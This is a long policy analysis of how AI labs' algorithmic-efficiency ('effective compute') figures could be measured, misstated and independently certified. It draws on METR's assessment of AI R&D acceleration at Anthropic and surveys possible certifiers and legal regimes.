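| Assumes that it is 1.9 | 7.7 | Fits with other values |
| Reports only coding tests | 9 | Scores on all the tests |
| Reports only science tests | 2 | Scores on all the tests |

Fitting errors are the hardest to catch. Suppose the lab has trained its baseline at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and draws each curve through the smallest and largest runs. Whether it assumes an irreducible loss of 1.7, 1.8 or 1.9, the curve passes within about 0.2% of the middle run's loss. Ordinary variation between runs could hide a difference that small, yet the multiplier triples across that range of assumptions. Published estimates of irreducible loss differ by even more. A fourth baseline run at 10^25 FLOP would narrow the multiplier to between 2.9 and 6.3, and would use a tenth of the compute of the final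 model.

A lab can also get a larger figure by measuring against an older recipe, without making any mistake, so an examiner should always report the baseline's date with the figure.

Selecting the best of many variants adds a subtler error when the lab multiplies the gains from separate techniques. Suppose random variation between runs changes the remaining loss by about 1%. If the lab tries 20 useless variants of a component and keeps the best, that variant will on average look almost 2% better than it is, which on this curve is worth a gain of 1.13x. If the lab does this for five components and multiplies the results, it will report a gain of almost 1.9x that is entirely noise. The lab can correct this by running the final version again, as METR did with the speedrun agents. But the examiner needs to know how many variants the lab tried to judge how large the error could be.

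An examiner could help most by choosing some of the tests. If the examiner picks a training run size the lab hasn't tried and a test it hasn't used, the lab can't have selected either to get a favorable result. Training the baseline once more at 10^24 FLOP would be a small run for a company that trains models with a hundred times as much compute. Freezing the baseline and the tests before the new recipe exists would also help, because the lab couldn't choose them to favor the recipe.

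A lab can summarise its evidence in good faith and still make errors that nobody sees until an outsider looks at the data. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research. Anthropic had cited a small staff survey as evidence that its models couldn't yet automate research, but it had counted one missing answer as a negative one when summarising the results. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought that the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish this.

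### Reasons to overstate or understate

Labs have reasons to push the figure in both directions. A large multiplier suggests talented researchers, attracts investors and recruits, and may discourage smaller competitors. These motives were probably strong at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the company planned a public share sale in November that could be the largest ever.

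A small multiplier keeps a lab below its own safety triggers. Under Anthropic's old fourfold trigger, reporting growth of 3.5x instead of 4.5x would have avoided a new assessment. Under the current policy, the promise to delay a dangerous model lapses if the company lacks a significant lead, so a company that didn't want to delay would have a reason to play down its lead. A small figure also reveals less to competitors, who would know there is something to look for if they learned that a rival had found a 5x gain.

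A lab may give a large number to investors and a small one to regulators. An examiner who sees both has an advantage over one who sees only what the lab sends its regulator.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest precedent for an examination of this kind. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up was due to AI doing research, and whether anything would stop it. An audit of effective compute would need much of the same evidence, though that was not what METR set out to do.

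The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

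The access was broad. METR's list of what it saw, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes:

- historical data on algorithmic efficiency and model strength, for both pretraining and reinforcement learning
- improvements in compute utilisation, in data efficiency and in the efficiency of running models
- training compute in many areas
- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amount that agents spent on them
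- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- surveys in which employees estimated how much AI sped up their work

METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive. The two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. METR thought these two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. An outside team could hardly have done the work without such help, but the lab's own staff therefore prepared some of the evidence.

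In principle, an examiner would need the first items on the list to check a multiplier. Whether METR saw the baseline recipes and the failed comparisons isn't public, because Anthropic also redacted the detailed description of the data. METR didn't test the unreleased models itself, so its results depend on scores that Anthropic produced. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the models.

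### A rate of 1.9 times the past

METR's main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

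The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The access changed the answer. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. An outsider with only the public models would have had a weaker case that anything had changed.

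The possible errors that METR lists are similar to those in the table above, and one is a weak baseline. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, or if its older scores were too low, the later speed-up looks larger than it was. METR found some sign of this when it included models from all developers, which reduced the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

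The choice of metric can also affect the figure. The AECI consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI systems may be improving faster on those than on open-ended work. They also already score close to the maximum on many of its benchmarks.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which places it in the algorithmic multiplier. In Anthropic's policy, effective compute grows 9x in a normal year, with 3x each from physical compute and algorithms. If the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, a year at 1.9 times the normal pace brings 9^1.9, or about 65x. With physical compute still growing 3x, algorithms would have improved by about 22x instead of 3x.

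| Pace compared with a normal year | Growth in effective compute | Growth in the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9x | 3x |
| 1.1 | 11x | 3.7x |
| 1.5 | 27x | 9x |
| 1.9 | 65x | 22x |
| 2.8 | 470x | 157x |

These are illustrations based on round numbers from a policy document, and the last row is hard to believe. Part of the rise in scores may come from models using more compute for each answer, which the calculation counts as better recipes. But the table shows why the redacted figures matter. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of its algorithmic progress, while everyone else has to work backwards from benchmark scores, where a modest range in the scores produces an enormous range in the multiplier.

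METR's result also compares Anthropic only with itself. A speed-up of 1.9 is equally consistent with the company being ahead of OpenAI, level with it or behind. If OpenAI's progress had also doubled in speed, neither company would have gained on the other. To compare the two labs' speed-ups, METR would have to do the same work at the second lab. Even then, the baseline ratio would be unknown unless someone also ran both labs' models or recipes on the same tests.

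### What Anthropic redacted

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely state its conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, but it couldn't insist on publishing any of the evidence.

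According to Bot Mutiny, METR's table of what it saw but could not describe includes key intermediate measures, the estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The published version therefore omits the multipliers and anything a reader could use to calculate them.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended them in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and give other labs "a roadmap" for going faster, worsening the risks that concern METR.

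This argument is strong for a description of a new training method, which would help a competitor a great deal, but weak for a single number, such as the growth in the multiplier over the past year against a baseline that the lab names only by date. The number would help much less, though competitors would learn from it that large gains are available. Anthropic's statement doesn't distinguish between the two. Without the number, the public can't tell whether METR's 1.9 agrees with Anthropic's own efficiency measurements or only with its benchmark scores.

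METR also says that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine it. Publishing everything would have let other people try to interpret and combine the evidence, though it wouldn't have settled the question.

A lab can also keep evidence out of view without redacting it, by not including it in a report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no specific redactions to comment on in Anthropic's February Risk Report, which nevertheless relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a survey that it only summarised.

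According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety, midway through the work and before METR had reached any conclusion on it. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed that labs report how they allocate compute, and said that the company would let embedded outside evaluators monitor such figures. Dropping the check doesn't strictly contradict this, since those evaluators are a separate project, but nobody outside Anthropic has yet verified the allocation.

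METR depends on companies for this kind of access, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Readers should bear that in mind when reading its mild descriptions of the redactions.

### Whether research compute explains the speed-up

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but said that this was very uncertain and that some of its evidence was weak. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

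Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR left out an important input. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If AI lets them produce twice as many ideas, the company has a strong reason to give them more compute to test them with. He uses a simple model of research:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour and the company doubles its R&D compute to match, progress doubles. Labour contributes a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46x, and compute contributes 2^0.45, or 1.37x, which is a 55% to 45% split on a logarithmic scale. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% unexplained. If Anthropic had kept R&D compute fixed, AI would have had to make its researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of progress.

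METR's finding about compute doesn't answer this, because it ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which is a different part of the budget. METR also saw no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, as one would expect if the company could add more.

Tadepalli concedes that the objection is weak in assuming each additional chip costs Anthropic the same, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by a language model. If chips get more expensive as Anthropic buys more, or if it has to take them from paying customers, it would add less compute and AI would deserve more of the credit. By his calculation, AI's share would reach 80% only if the marginal cost of compute rose about 2.5x with every doubling. That seems steep, but the price of chips for a company growing as fast as Anthropic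 isn't public.

Neither physical compute nor the multiplier includes experiments, so the dispute doesn't change Anthropic's effective compute today, but it does affect any forecast. If research compute explains over a third of the speed-up, a rival with equally good AI and twice the research compute should improve faster than Anthropic. An examiner forecasting where two labs will be in a year would then need to see their research budgets as well as their recipes. The allocation check that Anthropic dropped might have provided part of that information.

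### Anthropic's warning threshold

A measurement of 1.9 is awkwardly close to the doubled pace that Anthropic's current policy treats as its threshold for accelerated research.

In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported. Anthropic still assessed the risk from automated research as "low", but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that it did so with less confidence than before, because its best tests of research tasks had saturated. Once models pass all the tests, the judgement has to rest on estimates of the pace of research.

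METR also read the private version, which was less certain. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. "Not yet by a factor of 2" accurately describes 1.97, but most readers would take it to mean a much lower figure. KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

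METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that thezvi quotes, saying that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration "has already been crossed".

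The evidence isn't precise enough to settle whether the pace has doubled. METR's October estimate was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the error is roughly lognormal, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2, and that ignores the choices of method that moved the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9. What Anthropic has to do at the threshold therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. It should already be acting if it has to act unless it can show that the pace hasn't doubled, but it could wait a long time if someone first has to show that the pace has doubled.

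The policy leaves that determination to Anthropic. In his statement of 5 November, which ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish said that in the coming weeks the company would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing, including where it stood against the policy.

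## Who could credibly certify a figure

Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed its warning threshold, and other labs' efficiency claims are also self-reported. An outsider could check a figure and vouch for it, as auditors do for company accounts, though nobody seems to do this yet. The certificate would give a model's effective compute relative to a named and dated baseline, with a margin of error.

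### What a certifier needs

A credible certifier would need:

- access to the lab's current recipe, its baseline recipe and the scaling runs behind the multiplier
- enough skill to repeat some of those runs and to notice a badly tuned baseline
- independence from the lab's money and from its goodwill
- a view of more than one lab
- the ability to keep secrets
- the power to publish what it finds, or to penalise a lab that misleads it

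*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that outsiders who see only the final version of a model, shortly before release, miss dangers that arise while the company is still training it or using it internally. Testing only the finished model is even less adequate for certifying effective compute, because that model contains no trace of how carefully its developer tuned last year's recipe.

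A lab's goodwill matters as much as money, because the lab can end an evaluator's access. Greater access can also make it harder to publish freely, since a certifier who knows more can do more damage by leaking, and a lab that fears leaks will want more control over what the certifier publishes.

### Comparing labs without pooling their secrets

Only someone with evidence from both labs can estimate the baseline ratio. In the earlier example, lab A reports an effective compute of 6 × 10^26 FLOP and lab B reports 4.5 × 10^26, each measured against its own baseline. An examiner at A can confirm A's figure without learning anything about B's baseline. If an examiner at B finds that B's baseline would need 3 × 10^26 FLOP to match A's model on an agreed test, the baseline ratio is 3/6, or 0.5. A's effective compute in B's units is then 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so B is ahead by 1.5x.

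Whoever does this calculation needs three numbers but doesn't need to see either lab's recipe, so two teams could each examine one lab and pass their results to a third party. But separate teams will tune and extrapolate differently, and those differences will affect the ratio. A single team can treat both labs alike, and would notice if one had tuned its old recipe carefully and the other hadn't. But a team that did this for the whole industry would know every lab's secrets, which would make it an obvious target for spies and recruiters.

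Publishing the ratio can also reveal how good a lab's recipe is. If the certifier announces that B is ahead by 1.5x, B can divide its own effective compute of 4.5 × 10^26 by 1.5 and learn that A's is 3 × 10^26 in B's units. If B also knows from outside estimates that A used about 10^26 FLOP, it can work out that A's recipe has a multiplier of about 3 on B's baseline, twice that of B's own recipe.

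The certifier could publish a range, such as "within a factor of two", instead of an exact figure. This would lose little precision, since even a side-by-side test leaves the comparison uncertain by about that much. Sometimes a yes or no would be enough. Anthropic's promise to delay a dangerous model depends on whether the company has a significant lead, and a certifier could answer that without giving a number.

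### How the candidates rate

The ratings below are judgements, and the rest of the section gives the reasons for them.

| Candidate | Access to recipes | Skill | Independence | Sees several labs | Keeps secrets | Can publish or penalise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab itself | Full | High | None | No | Yes | Publishes what it chooses | A source of evidence, not a certifier |
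| Commercial auditor paid by the lab | If the lab agrees | Varies | Weak | Possibly | Yes | Weak | Could certify the operation count |
| Non-profit evaluator | If the lab agrees | High | From money, not goodwill | Yes, in METR's case | Probably | Publishes, with redactions | Best available for one lab's multiplier |
| UK and US government institutes | If the lab agrees | High | Strong, apart from politics | Yes | Yes | Weak | Good for comparisons if they had legal powers |
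| EU AI Office | Partial, by law | Limited, but can hire experts | Strong | Yes | Yes | Strong | Strongest powers, but for a different purpose |
| Joint industry body | Unlikely | Borrowed from members | Weak | Yes | Doubtful | Weak | Could write the rules, not apply them |
| Clean team set up by rivals | Full | High | Each lab checks the other | Two or more | If its members never return to a lab | None | Best measurement, hardest to arrange |

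### The lab and the firms it pays

A lab has the recipes and skill to calculate its own figure, but that figure is what needs checking. Legal liability could make it a little more credible. US securities law lets investors sue a listed company over misleading statements, so a multiplier in a company filing would be more credible than one in a blog post. But the law wouldn't require the company to publish a multiplier, or to choose a sensible baseline if it did.

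Commercial auditors are used to keeping clients' secrets and following written procedures, so they could certify an operation count without much trouble. Judging whether engineers tuned an old training recipe well enough for a fair comparison takes people who have trained large models, and few audit firms employ them.

Certifiers' independence is a bigger problem. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the labs they assess.

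Accounting went through the same dispute. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, the US Congress barred accounting firms from selling many consulting services to the listed companies they audit. A similar rule would bar Accenture from certifying Anthropic's figure, but it would not rule out every commercial auditor. An auditor with no other business with the lab would be more credible, and more so if its fee came from a fund that all the labs paid into and had no say over.

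### Embedded evaluators

In his September essay, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as the first of three steps. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, each leading company would give a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check whether it follows its stated practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would finally seek a wider international agreement. Limiting the rate of progress would require a measure of progress that means the same thing at every company, and effective compute on a common scale is one candidate.

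Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised the same kind of access. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI also supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express. Some members of Congress wanted more, including Ro Khanna, who called for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal liability (The Tribune, *It doesn't go nearly far enough*, 2026).

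METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's access system. Six of its researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without permission, and those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's consent to publish.

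Anthropic compared giving independent researchers employee-level access to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison weakens Anthropic's case. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, noting that big banks get whole teams of rotating examiners.

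Krell is right about auditing a whole lab, but checking a single figure takes much less work. METR's study of Anthropic's pace took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks. Doing as much at five labs twice a year would take about 280 person-weeks, or six people working full time. Rerunning old recipes would add to that, as would starting at a lab where nobody had yet collected the records.

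METR also comes closest to seeing inside several labs. It is funded by donations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all given it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess companies one by one and combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry. Those assessments were to cover the risk of losing control of AI systems, but a comparison of effective compute would need the same structure.

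On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger quoted earlier as thezvi, praised the choice in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but argued that the access falls short of what Altman had promised. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and expects to test the company's monitoring systems. It will see versions of the model saved during the run, but the published terms don't mention old recipes or scaling runs. METR has seen efficiency data at Anthropic but, as far as outsiders can tell, not the equivalent at OpenAI, so it can't yet estimate the ratio between their baselines.

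Goodfire's independence is less clear. It will help OpenAI's researchers debug training runs, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, an idea Goodfire turned down.

The labs may also prevent any evaluator from making the comparison. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, to prevent leaks, they were discussing having employees watch the embedded teams and banning evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. If the ban applied to individuals, METR could send different people to each lab and have a third group combine their numbers, but if it applied to whole organisations, no organisation could have evaluators embedded at two labs at once.

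### What the labs can remove

Amodei called for embedded evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters reported that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published, and that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval of the full text.

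The redaction terms affect what METR can publish about effective compute. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't public from METR's study of the company's pace, but for the embedded team's work it can ask METR to remove only certain categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. If few other categories can be removed, METR could publish a multiplier against a baseline identified only by date, but not the underlying design choices.

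Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI is tighter in one respect, because Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. An examiner who wanted to know how much tuning an old recipe received might have no source except the engineers who did the tuning. If OpenAI declined to confirm their account, Apollo could still report that OpenAI had declined. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

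Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions to METR's study on both commercial and safety grounds. He called the decision a trade-off and said Anthropic was "continuing to assess the pros and cons", according to ETV Bharat.

The safety reason is serious, since a published training method would help careless developers too. But a company with no concern for safety would have removed much the same material for commercial reasons and could have given the same explanation, so outsiders can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction. McCandlish is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, and the company was weeks from selling shares when it made these choices.

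METR complained that the public now has to rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal. It added that it couldn't describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they covered. Readers can't check a certificate like that, so its value depends entirely on the signer's reputation.

A second reader could ease the problem without publishing the full text. In March, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and described the redactions in its public review. A government institute could do the same for METR by reading the full 100 pages and stating publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Competitors would learn almost nothing from a positive verdict, and the public would have a second opinion.

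### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for dangerous capabilities. Neither depends on labs for money, and both have tested models from more than one leading lab. Governments also have better ways to punish leaks than non-profits do. An American federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authorisation can go to prison.

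But both institutes have worked mainly by agreement with the developers, so a lab can refuse a request for its baseline recipe. They also answer to governments with their own interests, since the United States is racing China and the UK wants AI companies to invest there. An institute with the legal right to inspect several labs would be a better certifier than METR, but without that right it has about the same access and less freedom to criticise.

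### What the law allows

None of the laws and proposals on offer seems to cover effective compute. Some would give a certifier part of the evidence it needs.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand a developer's technical documentation, which must include the number of operations used in training, the training time and the main design choices. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials must protect the trade secrets they see.

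No other candidate has powers comparable to the AI Office's over so many labs. But those powers are for checking whether developers comply with the Act, and no duty in the Act depends on a multiplier. The documentation describes the current model, so the AI Office would have no obvious ground for demanding last year's training recipe. The Act also generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, although developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The AI Office's powers are therefore weakest for unreleased models, where an outside comparison is most useful.

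The Commission's power to change that threshold as algorithms improve offers the best opportunity to certify a figure. To use this power well, the Commission would have to know how fast training recipes are improving at several labs, and it could invite them to submit measurements against a common reference. A lab could decline, but the Commission would then set the threshold using figures from that lab's rivals.

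The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency bills that Anthropic backed. SB 53 makes developers publish their safety frameworks. If the Illinois bill follows the same model, a certifier could compare a lab's published documents with what it does, but would not get its scaling runs.

A lab can also write a weaker document for the law than for itself. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz takes this as proof that the company will make one submission for the law and another "for real".

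Two California bills address who certifies AI labs. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits over harm their models caused. That would give labs a reason to volunteer for inspection, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. In November, Amodei argued instead that obeying AI rules shouldn't shield a company from liability. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct and a way to report misconduct. The register could exclude auditors who sell consulting to the labs they audit, but it wouldn't give the remaining auditors access to the labs.

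**The White House accord.** NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that in September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The voluntary pledge concerns safety practices, capabilities and whether models follow human intentions, so a lab could fulfill it without showing anyone a scaling curve. NPR found that without uniform rules, evaluators face a "lopsided power dynamic" and possible conflicts of interest.

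The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would come closest to giving one body the access it needs to certify an effective compute figure. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to hand over code, training data, model weights and architecture details on request, or face daily fines. The programme would sit in the Department of Energy, whose laboratories already guard nuclear weapons secrets and run some of the world's largest supercomputers. The department could train models with two labs' recipes side by side. The bill is meant to prevent dangerous incidents, though, so Congress would have to add comparing labs' effective compute to its purposes.

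Amodei's November proposals would also make inspection compulsory. According to Mathur, government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block training or release. The law would require embedded evaluators. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the White House accord but thought it insufficient, because one company backing out of its commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

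Federal legislation of this kind is some way off. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts 56 Democratic senators after the November elections. A bill needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster and 67 to override a veto from a president who opposes binding rules. He expects narrower measures to pass first, such as stronger protection for model weights.

### Rules that suit the leading labs

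Critics object that Amodei's rules would protect his own company. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that people should be wary when someone with so large a stake in the AI race calls for aggressive regulation. Anthropic's conduct gives the objection some support. It shared a draft bill with Congress, later leaked, that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that critics, including Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, thought the bill would also make it very hard for the government to block a model. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying a model and supporting export controls.

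The objection is weaker against Anthropic's published framework of June 2026. The Decoder reports that it would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An audit would be a small burden for a company of that size. The side-by-side test described earlier would cost about $4 million, which is 0.4% of a $1 billion research budget, compared with 8% for a start-up with $50 million.

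For effective compute, a lab is more likely to gain an advantage through the details of the test. If the reference recipe resembled one lab's own designs, that lab could tune it well and predict its own score. A leading lab might also press for a test that rewards what its models do best. Even the order of Astra and Fable 5.1 on the capability indexes depends on what the index rewards. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that new rules shouldn't concentrate power in a few companies or put more cautious labs at a disadvantage. A certifier that let the labs write its tests would probably concentrate power in this way.

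A joint industry body has the same problem. The Frontier Model Forum has already published rules for counting compute, and it could usefully write a reference recipe too. But its members fund it, and each would hesitate to give secrets to an organisation that its rivals help run.

### Rivals, clean teams and competition law

Two labs could also make the comparison themselves, using a method from merger reviews. Companies that plan to merge remain competitors until the deal closes, so competition law restricts what they can tell each other. They often give sensitive data to a "clean team", a small group of outside consultants or of staff who play no part in pricing and sales. The team analyzes the data, and lawyers check that only aggregated results reach the two companies.

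A clean team for effective compute would train both labs' current recipes side by side and report a range. Each lab would watch for favouritism towards the other, which gives the result some credibility even without an independent sponsor. This check fails when both labs want the same result. If a high figure would bring both labs under regulatory scrutiny, neither has a reason to complain that the team's figures are too low.

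The merger version also works because it is temporary. Once the companies have merged, they no longer need to protect their secrets from each other. Labs will stay rivals, and engineers who have studied both recipes can't forget them. One safeguard would be to bar these engineers from joining a lab for a year or two, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids most agreements that restrict where people can work next. The labs could instead promise not to hire them, but that is legally risky, since the US Justice Department sued Google, Apple and four other technology companies in 2010 over promises not to recruit each other's staff.

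American courts treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal in itself, but usually judge an exchange of information by its effects. The EU's rules are similar, though stricter about exchanging future plans. Old or aggregated figures from a third party are fairly safe under both. The figures most worth comparing are the effective compute of labs' next models, but sharing those with a rival is riskier because it reveals plans for future products.

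The greatest risk comes from what labs might do with the figures. If two labs agreed that whoever was ahead would slow down, a court could see them as a cartel, even if their motive was safety. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

The Justice Department can state in advance whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement under antitrust law. Congress can also create an exemption, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. An exemption that covered only measurement would let a certifier compare labs, while any agreement to slow down would remain subject to antitrust law. Without an exemption, the labs' lawyers will probably prefer evaluators who each examine only one lab.
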